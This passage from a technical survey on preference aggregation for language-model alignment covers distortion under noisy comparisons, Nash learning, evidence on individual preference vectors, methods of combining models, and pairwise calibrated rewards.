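The second assumption is that, for every direction in feature space, the developer can find a prompt and two responses whose embeddings differ in that direction. A voter's answers across many directions show how they trade one feature against another, which the win rate for a single pair can't show. Ge and colleagues treat this as a theoretical upper limit and leave open what a developer can learn from a limited set of comparisons.

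Their result also holds when the answers contain random errors, provided that all the vectors have length 1. The same symmetry holds, but the constant c is smaller, so the developer needs more voters. If the lengths differ and the answers follow the Bradley-Terry model, a voter with a vector ten times as long counts for more in the average, but less than ten times as much. *The Sign Estimator* identifies a related problem in the standard reward fit, which can give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little. Comparisons between nearly identical options would reduce the weighting error, because the logistic curve is almost straight near zero. But each answer would be close to a coin toss, so the developer would need far more answers.

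### When noise carries information

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, drop the linear structure and ask how much welfare a developer can lose when voters answer noisily. Utilities are between 0 and 1, and a voter picks a over b with probability σ(κ·(u(a) − u(b))), where σ is the logistic function. A larger κ means less noise. With κ = 5, a voter picks the better option 99% of the time when the utilities differ by 1 and 62% of the time when they differ by 0.1. Noisy answers therefore contain some information about how strongly voters prefer an option, which error-free answers do not.

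In the group of two camps with κ = 5, the win rates are no longer the same for the two values of b.

| | b = 0.7 | b = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 50.2% | 60.2% |
| B over C | 65.5% | 56.7% |
| A over C | 59.9% | 59.9% |

If the developer samples the options equally often, B has the highest Borda score when b = 0.7 and A has the highest when b = 0.45. A reward with free scores then selects the option with the larger sum of utilities in both cases, which it fails to do when voters make no errors.

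The information is still incomplete. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each voter answers one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

D = (κ/2)·(1 + e^−κ)/(1 − e^−κ)

when there are many options. D is about 1.08 for κ = 1, 2.53 for κ = 5 and 5 for κ = 10.

The proof constructs a case where comparisons can't identify the best option. A small minority values option *a* at 1 and everything else at 0, while everyone else values *a* at 0 and every other option at a tiny ε. With κ = 5 and ε = 0.01, a minority of about 2.5% makes every win rate exactly 50%. Every comparison is then random, so no rule can find *a* except by luck. But *a* has an average utility of about 0.025, which is 2.53 times that of each other option, at slightly less than 0.01.

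If each voter answers several comparisons, a rule could in principle use which answers come from the same person to find a. The bound still applies to any rule that gives an option at most an equal share of the probability when that option loses to every other option. The Borda rule and maximal lotteries are both such rules.

### The guarantee for Nash learning

Maximal lotteries, which Nash learning approximates, achieve the bound exactly. The proof replaces the logistic curve with straight lines. For utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

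σ(κ(u − v)) − ½ ≤ κ·(u/4 − ℓv), where ℓ = (σ(κ) − ½)/κ.

Here 1/4 is the slope of the logistic function at zero, and ℓ is the slope of the line joining its values at 0 and κ. Because the right side is linear, the inequality also holds for averages over voters and over lotteries. A maximal lottery wins at least half the time against any other lottery, including the one with the highest welfare. The left side is therefore at least zero on average, so a quarter of the maximal lottery's welfare is at least ℓ times the highest welfare. The distortion is then at most 1/(4ℓ) = D.

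The Borda rule has a distortion of at most D², or about 6.4 for κ = 5, and therefore so does a reward with free scores and no penalty. In the worst case, this distortion grows at least about as fast as κ, twice as fast as D. Outside the worst case, the Borda rule can do better than the maximal lottery. In the two-camp example with b = 0.7, A beats B by 50.2% to 49.8%, so the maximal lottery selects A, but the Borda rule selects B, the better option.

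The difference becomes much larger when the trained policy has to stay close to the original model, because the distortion of standard training can then grow exponentially with κ. In an example from Gölz and colleagues, most voters value response c at 1, a at 1/κ and b at 0, while a tiny minority values only b. Nearly all the comparisons involve c. Both a and b almost always lose to c, but b wins slightly more often because of the minority's votes, so it gets a higher reward than a. If the original model almost never produces c, training can do little except move probability between a and b. It moves probability to b, even though the average utility of a is exponentially higher.

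Nash learning keeps the guarantee of D in this setting, measured against the best policy that stays equally close to the original model. The guarantee holds whichever pairs the developer samples, provided every pair has some chance of appearing. The example against standard training requires a large mismatch between the responses in the comparisons and those the original model produces. It is an open question whether the exponential loss can also occur when the two match.

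### Comparing three options

Asking each annotator about three responses is another way to get more than one bit from a person. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue that three-way preferences are necessary when annotators belong to different groups and the developer does not know each annotator's group. Halpern and colleagues summarise the result as showing that, for linear rewards with Bradley-Terry answers, one comparison per annotator does not identify the mix of groups, but two do under mild conditions. The two descriptions are compatible because a person who picks the best of three responses has in effect answered two comparisons.

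The group of two camps and the other population from the discussion of proportional rules have the same pairwise votes, but asking voters to pick the best of the three options distinguishes them. The two camps choose A 60% of the time and C 40%, while the other population chooses A 60% and B 40%.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a training procedure by Chidambaram and colleagues that uses this kind of information to estimate the hidden groups and train a policy for each. These estimates could provide the group sizes that proportional rules need.

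Even with richer questions, a developer has to decide what an even split means. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) asks whether disagreement in comparison data comes from lasting differences between people, from ties that annotators had to break by picking one response, or from both. Halpern and colleagues point out that a population split evenly between strong opposing preferences produces the same single comparisons as one in which nobody cares. They suggest recording how long annotators take to answer, since response times can indicate how strong a preference is.

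## Whether the results hold for trained models

Theorems about linear preferences carry over to a trained language model only if people's preferences are linear in features that stay fixed during training. A developer who combines several models must also mix their responses the way a lottery does. Finally, the trained policy must respond to the reward in a way that preserves the reward's good properties. Results that use no features, such as the link between free scores and the Borda count, do not depend on the first condition.

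### Fixed and trained features

In the 2024 model by Ge and colleagues, the developer trains a linear reward layer on top of a frozen embedding. If the developer trains the embedding too, the finished reward is still linear in the finished embedding, but the features change while training fits the parameter vector. A theorem about the best parameter vector for given features then no longer describes the result of training, and voters' preferences may not be linear in the new features. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* likewise describes its guarantees as exact for a linear layer on a fixed representation and approximate if training changes the representation.

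Freezing the embedding may reduce accuracy only slightly. PRISM is a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries judged language models' answers in live conversations. In *PEBS* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter reward model fine-tuned on pooled PRISM comparisons correctly predicted 64.0% of choices by people outside the training data. A linear reward on a frozen embedding reached 63.3% in a separate experiment, described below. The two experiments used different base models and data splits, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

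### Whether individual preferences are linear in an embedding

The linear model also requires that each person's preferences correspond to some parameter vector. If they do, a reward with a separate vector for each person should predict people's choices better than a reward with one shared vector.

In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) appeared to find a large improvement of this kind. They modeled each person's reward as a weighted average of a few basic rewards, all linear in a frozen embedding. On PRISM, this predicted 71.0% of held-out choices, compared with 62.5% for one shared linear reward. On a dataset of Reddit summaries, the figures were 66.5% and 63.7%.

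The PRISM result does not hold up. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) found a fault in the code released with *LoRe*. The code stored each chosen response as plain text but each rejected response as a list, with brackets and quotation marks, so the rejected response could be identified by its punctuation. When they removed the fault, accuracy in their runs fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the pretrained reward model that supplied the embedding. They report that the *LoRe* team privately confirmed that the fault had affected its published figures.

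Eldagla and colleagues then ran their own test. They gave person i the parameter vector

θᵢ = θ̄ + δᵢ,

where θ̄ is the same for everybody and δᵢ is personal. To limit the amount of data needed, they built all these vectors from at most 20 common directions. They fitted the model to PRISM and to Community Alignment, a dataset of judgments by people in five countries.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
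|---|---|---|
| Pretrained reward model | 59.0% | 63.6% |
| Shared vector θ̄ only | 63.3% | 70.5% |

On Community Alignment, with 200 people and a median of 225 comparisons each, setting every personal term δᵢ to zero changed held-out accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The result was the same when the test included only people with more than 200 comparisons. For people outside the training data, fitting a personal term to five comparisons lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points.

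To check that the method could detect personal preferences, the researchers altered the PRISM embeddings so that two groups had opposite preferences along one direction. A personal vector then predicted 88% of choices, and a shared vector predicted 57%. The data would therefore have been enough to reveal strong linear differences between people. But these artificial preferences were linear in the embedding by construction, so the check does not show that the embedding contains the qualities people actually disagree about.

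Eldagla and colleagues took their embedding from a reward model with a single score for everybody, which may have discarded information about how people's preferences differ. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) give some evidence for this in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*. They simulated people who each liked or disliked 13 measurable features of a response, such as its length or its number of adverbs. They trained one reward model on comparisons labelled by person, so that it could learn features on which people differ. With 10 comparisons from each of 500 new simulated people, this model predicted about 70% of their choices. A second model learned its features from the same comparisons without the labels, and fitting a personal linear layer to it worked no better than leaving it unadapted.

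*Algorithmic Impact* tests linearity more directly, by fitting a separate utility function to each person and comparing a linear form with a quadratic one, which adds the square of each feature. The last column of the table shows how much welfare a developer would lose by assuming linear utilities if the quadratic ones were correct.

| Choices about | Comparisons per person | Linear accuracy | Quadratic accuracy | Welfare lost |
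|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney patients | 480 | 87.8% | 89.1% | 1.1% |
| Recipients of donated food | 45 | 79.5% | 77.6% | 0.9% |
| Trolley problems | 69 | 60.1% | 58.6% | 1.7% |
| Language-model responses | 57 | 74.5% | 77.3% | 4.0% |

The kidney data give the best evidence, because they include many comparisons per person and only five features. Some questions appeared more than once, and people contradicted their earlier answer 6.9% of the time, so no model of an individual could exceed 93.1% accuracy on those questions. The linear utility reached 89.9% and the quadratic one 92.5%. Assuming linearity is therefore slightly wrong for these people, but it changes few decisions.

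In the trolley data, the linear fits had an average log loss of 1.005 (lower is better). Always predicting 50% would score 0.693, so the fitted utilities were far too confident. The quadratic fits did even worse.

The responses in the last row come from Community Alignment, where Eldagla and colleagues found no benefit from personal vectors. The 74.5% does not contradict that finding, because the table has no shared vector for comparison. The two analyses also used different embeddings and samples of people, and Eldagla and colleagues held out whole conversation turns rather than single comparisons.

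There is good evidence that people's choices between language-model responses share a useful direction, but little evidence that each person has a stable direction of their own. This matters little if the group adds up utilities, because it then needs only the average parameter vector, but the Nash rule and any guarantee for individuals depend on how the vectors vary from person to person.

### Four ways to combine two models

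Proportional rules return a mixture, and a developer who has trained one model for each camp can mix the models in several ways. The simplest is to draw one model at random for each request. Suppose model i has weight wᵢ and gives response y with probability πᵢ(y). A voter with utility u(y) then has expected utility

Σ_y [w₁π₁(y) + w₂π₂(y)]·u(y) = w₁U(π₁) + w₂U(π₂),

where U(πᵢ) is the voter's expected utility under model i alone. This is exactly linear in the weights for any utility function over complete responses. The models can have any architecture, and the embedding plays no part.

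The second method averages the models' output probabilities. For a single choice among complete responses, this is the same calculation as the draw.

The third combines the models' *logits*, the scores that a language model exponentiates and rescales to get probabilities. Averaging two models' logits is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of their probabilities and rescaling the results to sum to 1.

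Suppose model 1 gives A, B and C with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and model 2 gives them with probabilities of 1%, 9% and 90%. With equal weights, both camps get the same expected utility from each mixture.

| | A | B | C | Utility if b = 0.7 | Utility if b = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw a model, or average probabilities | 45.5% | 9% | 45.5% | 0.518 | 0.496 |
| Average logits | 33.9% | 32.2% | 33.9% | 0.564 | 0.484 |

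When b = 0.7, the larger camp's utility is 0.963 under model 1 and 0.073 under model 2, and drawing one of the models at random gives the average, 0.518. Averaging the logits produces B 32% of the time, although each model produces it only 9% of the time, because a geometric mean favours responses that have a reasonable probability under both models. Whether everybody gains or loses from this depends on whether B is a good compromise. A guarantee about lotteries over the two models therefore does not cover averaged logits.

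Language models write one token at a time, so averaging two models' probabilities at each step can give different results from drawing one model at random to write the whole answer. Suppose an answer has ten sentences, and model 1 always argues for A while model 2 always argues for C, whatever the text so far. Drawing one model always gives a consistent answer. Averaging the probabilities before each sentence gives a consistent case for A in only one answer in 1,024, and the same for C. If each camp values only a consistent argument for its favourite, averaging lowers its expected utility from 0.5 to about 0.001. Averaging action probabilities caused the same problem for the shared heater.

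A developer can avoid this by updating the weights as the text grows. If s is the text so far, the next token t should have probability

[w₁π₁(s)·π₁(t | s) + w₂π₂(s)·π₂(t | s)] / [w₁π₁(s) + w₂π₂(s)].

This formula reproduces the single draw exactly. In the example, a first sentence in favour of A gives model 1 all the weight for the rest of the answer.

In the fourth method, the developer trains one copy of a model for each reward and then averages the copies' internal weights. Alexandre Ramé and colleagues proposed it in 2023 as *rewarded soups*. Bose and colleagues cite it as one of several methods that can serve any weighting of the rewards with only one model per reward.

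Weight averaging has no general guarantee because a network's output is not linear in its weights, so two models that behave identically can average to one that behaves differently. For example, a tiny model's log-odds of choosing A over C might be the product of two weights. Weights of (2, 2) and (−2, −2) both give log-odds of 4, so either model chooses A 98% of the time. Their average, (0, 0), gives log-odds of 0, so the averaged model chooses A 50% of the time.

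Copies of the same starting model are usually much closer together than this. Over a short enough distance, a model's probabilities are almost linear in its weights, so averaging the weights almost reproduces the draw. The error grows roughly with the square of the distance. If the copies differ only in the final layer, which produces the logits, averaging their weights is the same as averaging their logits for each token.

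### One model in place of a draw

*Algorithmic Impact* proves that in its linear setting a single parameter vector can give each voter the same expected gain as a random draw among models. In this setting, described earlier, a model chooses between pairs of responses with Bradley-Terry probabilities, and each voter's gain is linear in the model's impact vector. Different parameter vectors produce different impact vectors, unless they differ only in components that affect no choice. Every impact vector in the interior of the feasible set comes from some parameter vector. The average of several models' impact vectors is therefore the impact vector of a single model, except on the boundary of the set, where single models can only come arbitrarily close.

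This single model's parameters differ from the average of the others' parameters. For example, if the first of two responses is one unit higher on the only feature, a model with parameter 4 chooses it 98% of the time and a model with parameter 0 chooses it 50% of the time. Picking one of these two models with equal probability therefore leads to the first response 74% of the time. A single model needs a parameter of about 1.05 to match that rate, whereas the average parameter, 2, gives 88%.

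When there are more questions than features, one parameter vector usually cannot match the draw on every question. The vector matches each voter's average gain over the questions that users ask, so the developer has to know how often each kind of question comes up. The paper acknowledges that the developer may not be able to know this in practice.

The main application is random dictatorship. A developer can fit a parameter vector to each person, find the impact of that person's ideal model, and build one model with the average impact. The rule stays strategyproof because voters' expected gains are unchanged, but it produces less total welfare than the best model. In theory this loss has no upper limit, since a few people may have very strong preferences that the majority mildly opposes. On the four datasets, random dictatorship lost 16% of the best achievable welfare for kidneys, 26% for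 language-model responses, 31% for food donations and 42% for trolley problems. The loss was smaller where majorities were larger.

Standard training has a similar interpretation in this setting. Let x be the feature difference for a pair and μ the share of annotators who choose the first response. When the Bradley-Terry loss is at its minimum, the average of

x·(σ(⟨θ, x⟩) − μ)

over all pairs is zero. The fitted model therefore has the same impact vector as a procedure that asks a random annotator to answer each question. If annotators make no errors and each person's chance of labelling a pair is the same for every pair, this procedure is random dictatorship. The result holds only if users ask the same mix of questions as in training and the model keeps its Bradley-Terry probabilities. Most developers then optimise further against the reward, which changes those probabilities.

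Some people can be harmed even when the average result is good. When choices were nearly deterministic, standard training, random dictatorship and the model that maximised total welfare each left some of the 2,387 annotators in the Community Alignment data worse off than a model that picks at random. A developer can prevent this by requiring a minimum gain for each person, if some model meets all the requirements. Because every gain is linear in the impact vector, the best model that meets them still maximises a weighted sum of utilities, with extra weight for the people whose requirements bind. In the experiment, most of the loss to everyone else came from meeting the requirements of a small number of people.

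### From a reward to a policy

Even a reward with the right properties affects users only through the policy that training produces. With the usual penalty, the developer maximises

E[r(y)] − (1/β)·KL(π, π₀),

where π₀ is the original model, KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and the average is over responses from π. Written as a formula, the solution described earlier is

π*(y) = π₀(y)·e^(β·r(y)) / Z,

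where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. To confirm this, substitute r(y) = (1/β)·log(Z·π*(y)/π₀(y)) into the objective. It becomes (1/β)·log Z − (1/β)·KL(π, π*), which is largest when π equals π*.

Hollender and Kraiczy motivate PO by saying that a response which is better on every principle should get a higher reward and so be more likely to appear. The formula implies only that when r(a) exceeds r(b), training raises the odds of a against b by a factor of e^(β·(r(a) − r(b))). Response b may still be more likely than a if the original model gave it a much higher probability.

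Suppose every voter prefers response a to b and b to c, and the rewards for a, b and c are 1, 0.5 and 0, so the reward satisfies PO. The original model produces a, b and c with probabilities of 2%, 40% and 58%.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2% | 40% | 58% |
| β = 1 | 4.2% | 51.0% | 44.8% |
| β = 6 | 48.4% | 48.2% | 3.5% |
| β = 12 | 95.3% | 4.7% | less than 0.1% |

At β = 1, the policy gives b twelve times as often as a, although everybody prefers a. The two become equally likely only at β ≈ 6. For any finite β, the policy still sometimes gives b, so everybody would prefer to move that probability to a. A policy that has to stay near the original model therefore cannot satisfy PO over all lotteries.

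A fairer test compares a policy only with others that stay at least as close to the original model. A reward that satisfies PO on a list of responses can fail this test too. In the earlier example about accuracy and brevity, the first voter's rewards for three answers were 4, 3 and 2, the second voter's were 6, 7 and 4, and the group's were 13, 6 and 5. The group's reward satisfied PO on the list but was outside the cone of the voters. Suppose the original model gives each answer with equal probability.

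| Training | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Voter 1's utility | Voter 2's utility | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group's reward, β = 0.2 | 69% | 17% | 14% | 3.55 | 5.89 | 0.267 |
| Voter 1's reward, β = 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 3.58 | 6.06 | 0.266 |

Both voters prefer the second policy, and it is slightly closer to the original model. Under the group's reward, too much of the permitted change moves probability to the first answer, and too little moves it from the third answer to the second.

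A positively weighted sum of the voters' utilities cannot fail in this way. Training on such a sum gives the policy with the highest weighted sum of expected utilities among policies at least as close to the original. If one of those policies gave every voter higher expected utility, its weighted sum would be higher, a contradiction. Conversely, if the reward is outside the cone, moving in the direction from the geometric proof of Harsanyi's theorem gives a closer policy that no voter likes less. So Harsanyi's condition on the reward still applies when training includes the penalty, but PO on a list of responses does not ensure a good policy.

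By the same formula, if two policies come from the same original model with the same β, the geometric mean of their probabilities is proportional to π₀(y)·e^(β·(r₁(y) + r₂(y))/2), which is the policy for the average of the two rewards. Averaging log-probabilities over whole responses therefore adds up utilities, whereas drawing one of the models at random gives each reward's policy a share of the mixture. Averaging logits token by token only approximates the policy for the average reward, because the model rescales its probabilities at every token.

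These results all assume that training reaches the optimum and that the reward is accurate for the responses the policy produces. Halpern and colleagues warn in their survey that a large β can magnify reward errors that look minor. At β = 10, an error of 0.1 in a reward gap multiplies the odds by 2.7.

Accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons also predicts behaviour poorly. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) ranks reward models by their accuracy on a benchmark and separately by the quality of the responses they lead to. For proximal policy optimisation, the rank correlation was 0.37 with the paper's own benchmark and 0.03 and 0.14 with two others. For best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, the correlations were 0.26, 0.09 and 0.09.

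Barreto and colleagues had a more encouraging result with best-of-n sampling, though they tested it on simulated people whom they had built to have linear preferences. These people preferred responses selected using personalised rewards to those selected using a shared reward, and the advantage grew as n rose to 40.

### Several rewards instead of one

A single reward function has to rank one response above the other even when annotators disagree. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, instead train several reward functions and give each a weight. The set is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the reward functions that score the first higher equals the share of annotators who prefer it. The developer then trains a policy for each reward function and can pick one at random with probability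 proportional to its weight, show users several answers, or let them choose a policy.

For the group of two camps, a reward that ranks A over B over C with weight 0.6 and one that ranks C over B over A with weight 0.4 are together perfectly calibrated. Another solution exists because the population described earlier, in which nobody ranks C first, produces the same pairwise shares. Halpern and colleagues therefore aim to find any calibrated set rather than the true groups.

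Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally hard, even with one prompt and known shares for every pair, but a small set can come close. If we pick k annotators at random and give their reward functions equal weight, the expected squared error for a pair with share p is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). Some set of 25 rewards therefore has an average squared error of at most 0.01, or a typical error of about 10 percentage points. A developer cannot use this sampling method directly, because nobody observes the annotators' reward functions.

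Halpern and colleagues also prove that a developer can remove extreme rewards without losing too much calibration, but the bound is loose at realistic levels of disagreement. With a squared error of 0.01, it guarantees that at most half the weight belongs to rewards whose rate of disagreement with annotators exceeds 0.4 plus three times the lowest possible rate. In the least divided of their datasets, the average majority was 84%, so the lowest possible rate is about 16%, and a reward would count as extreme only if it disagreed with annotators more than about 88% of the time.

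Their practical method trains the rewards one at a time. The first reward fits the share of annotators who preferred each option in a pair. Each later reward fits the remaining error, and the developer then recalculates all the weights. On each of four datasets, they trained eight reward models, all starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Three datasets contained human judgments, with about four to eight annotators per pair, and the fourth used scores from ten existing reward models.

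They compared the result with the lowest error that any single deterministic reward could achieve. On a pair that splits 60–40, such a reward predicts 100% for one side, so its squared error is at least 0.4², or 0.16. Sets of two to four rewards had lower error than the single-reward minimum on held-out prompts in all four datasets, and the improvement levelled off at about six rewards. The rewards also ranked new responses differently, so they were not near-copies.

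However, the limit is a weak standard. It does not apply to a single Bradley-Terry reward that a developer reads as a probability. Such a reward cannot match every set of shares, but it could do much better than one that always predicts 100%.

Calibration is also defined on the rewards rather than the policies. Suppose the original model gives A 90% of the time and C 10%, and the two rewards prefer A and C by one unit each, with weights 0.6 and 0.4. At β = 1, the first policy gives A 96% of the time and the second 77%. Choosing between the policies at random with the same weights gives A 88% of the time, far from the calibrated 60%. At β = 10, it gives A almost exactly 60% of the time. Halpern and colleagues define calibration on rewards mainly because it is easier to work with, and acknowledge that it could be defined on policies instead.

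### Measuring unanimity violations

In their experiments with large reward models, Eldagla, Barreto, Halpern and their colleagues measured accuracy, calibration or the quality of chosen responses, but not how often a reward reverses a unanimous preference. Nasipuri and colleagues came closest to measuring this in their slack experiments, but they tested linear rewards on the same elections they had used to fit them.

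A test on a full-scale reward model would be fairly simple with data that record several judgments per pair. A researcher could take the pairs on which all the annotators agree and count how often the trained reward model ranks them the other way. As with LCPO, a few annotators may agree by chance, so many apparent violations would involve preferences that are not unanimous in the population. More annotators per pair would reduce this problem, and using written principles in place of annotators would largely avoid it, because a developer can evaluate every principle on every pair.
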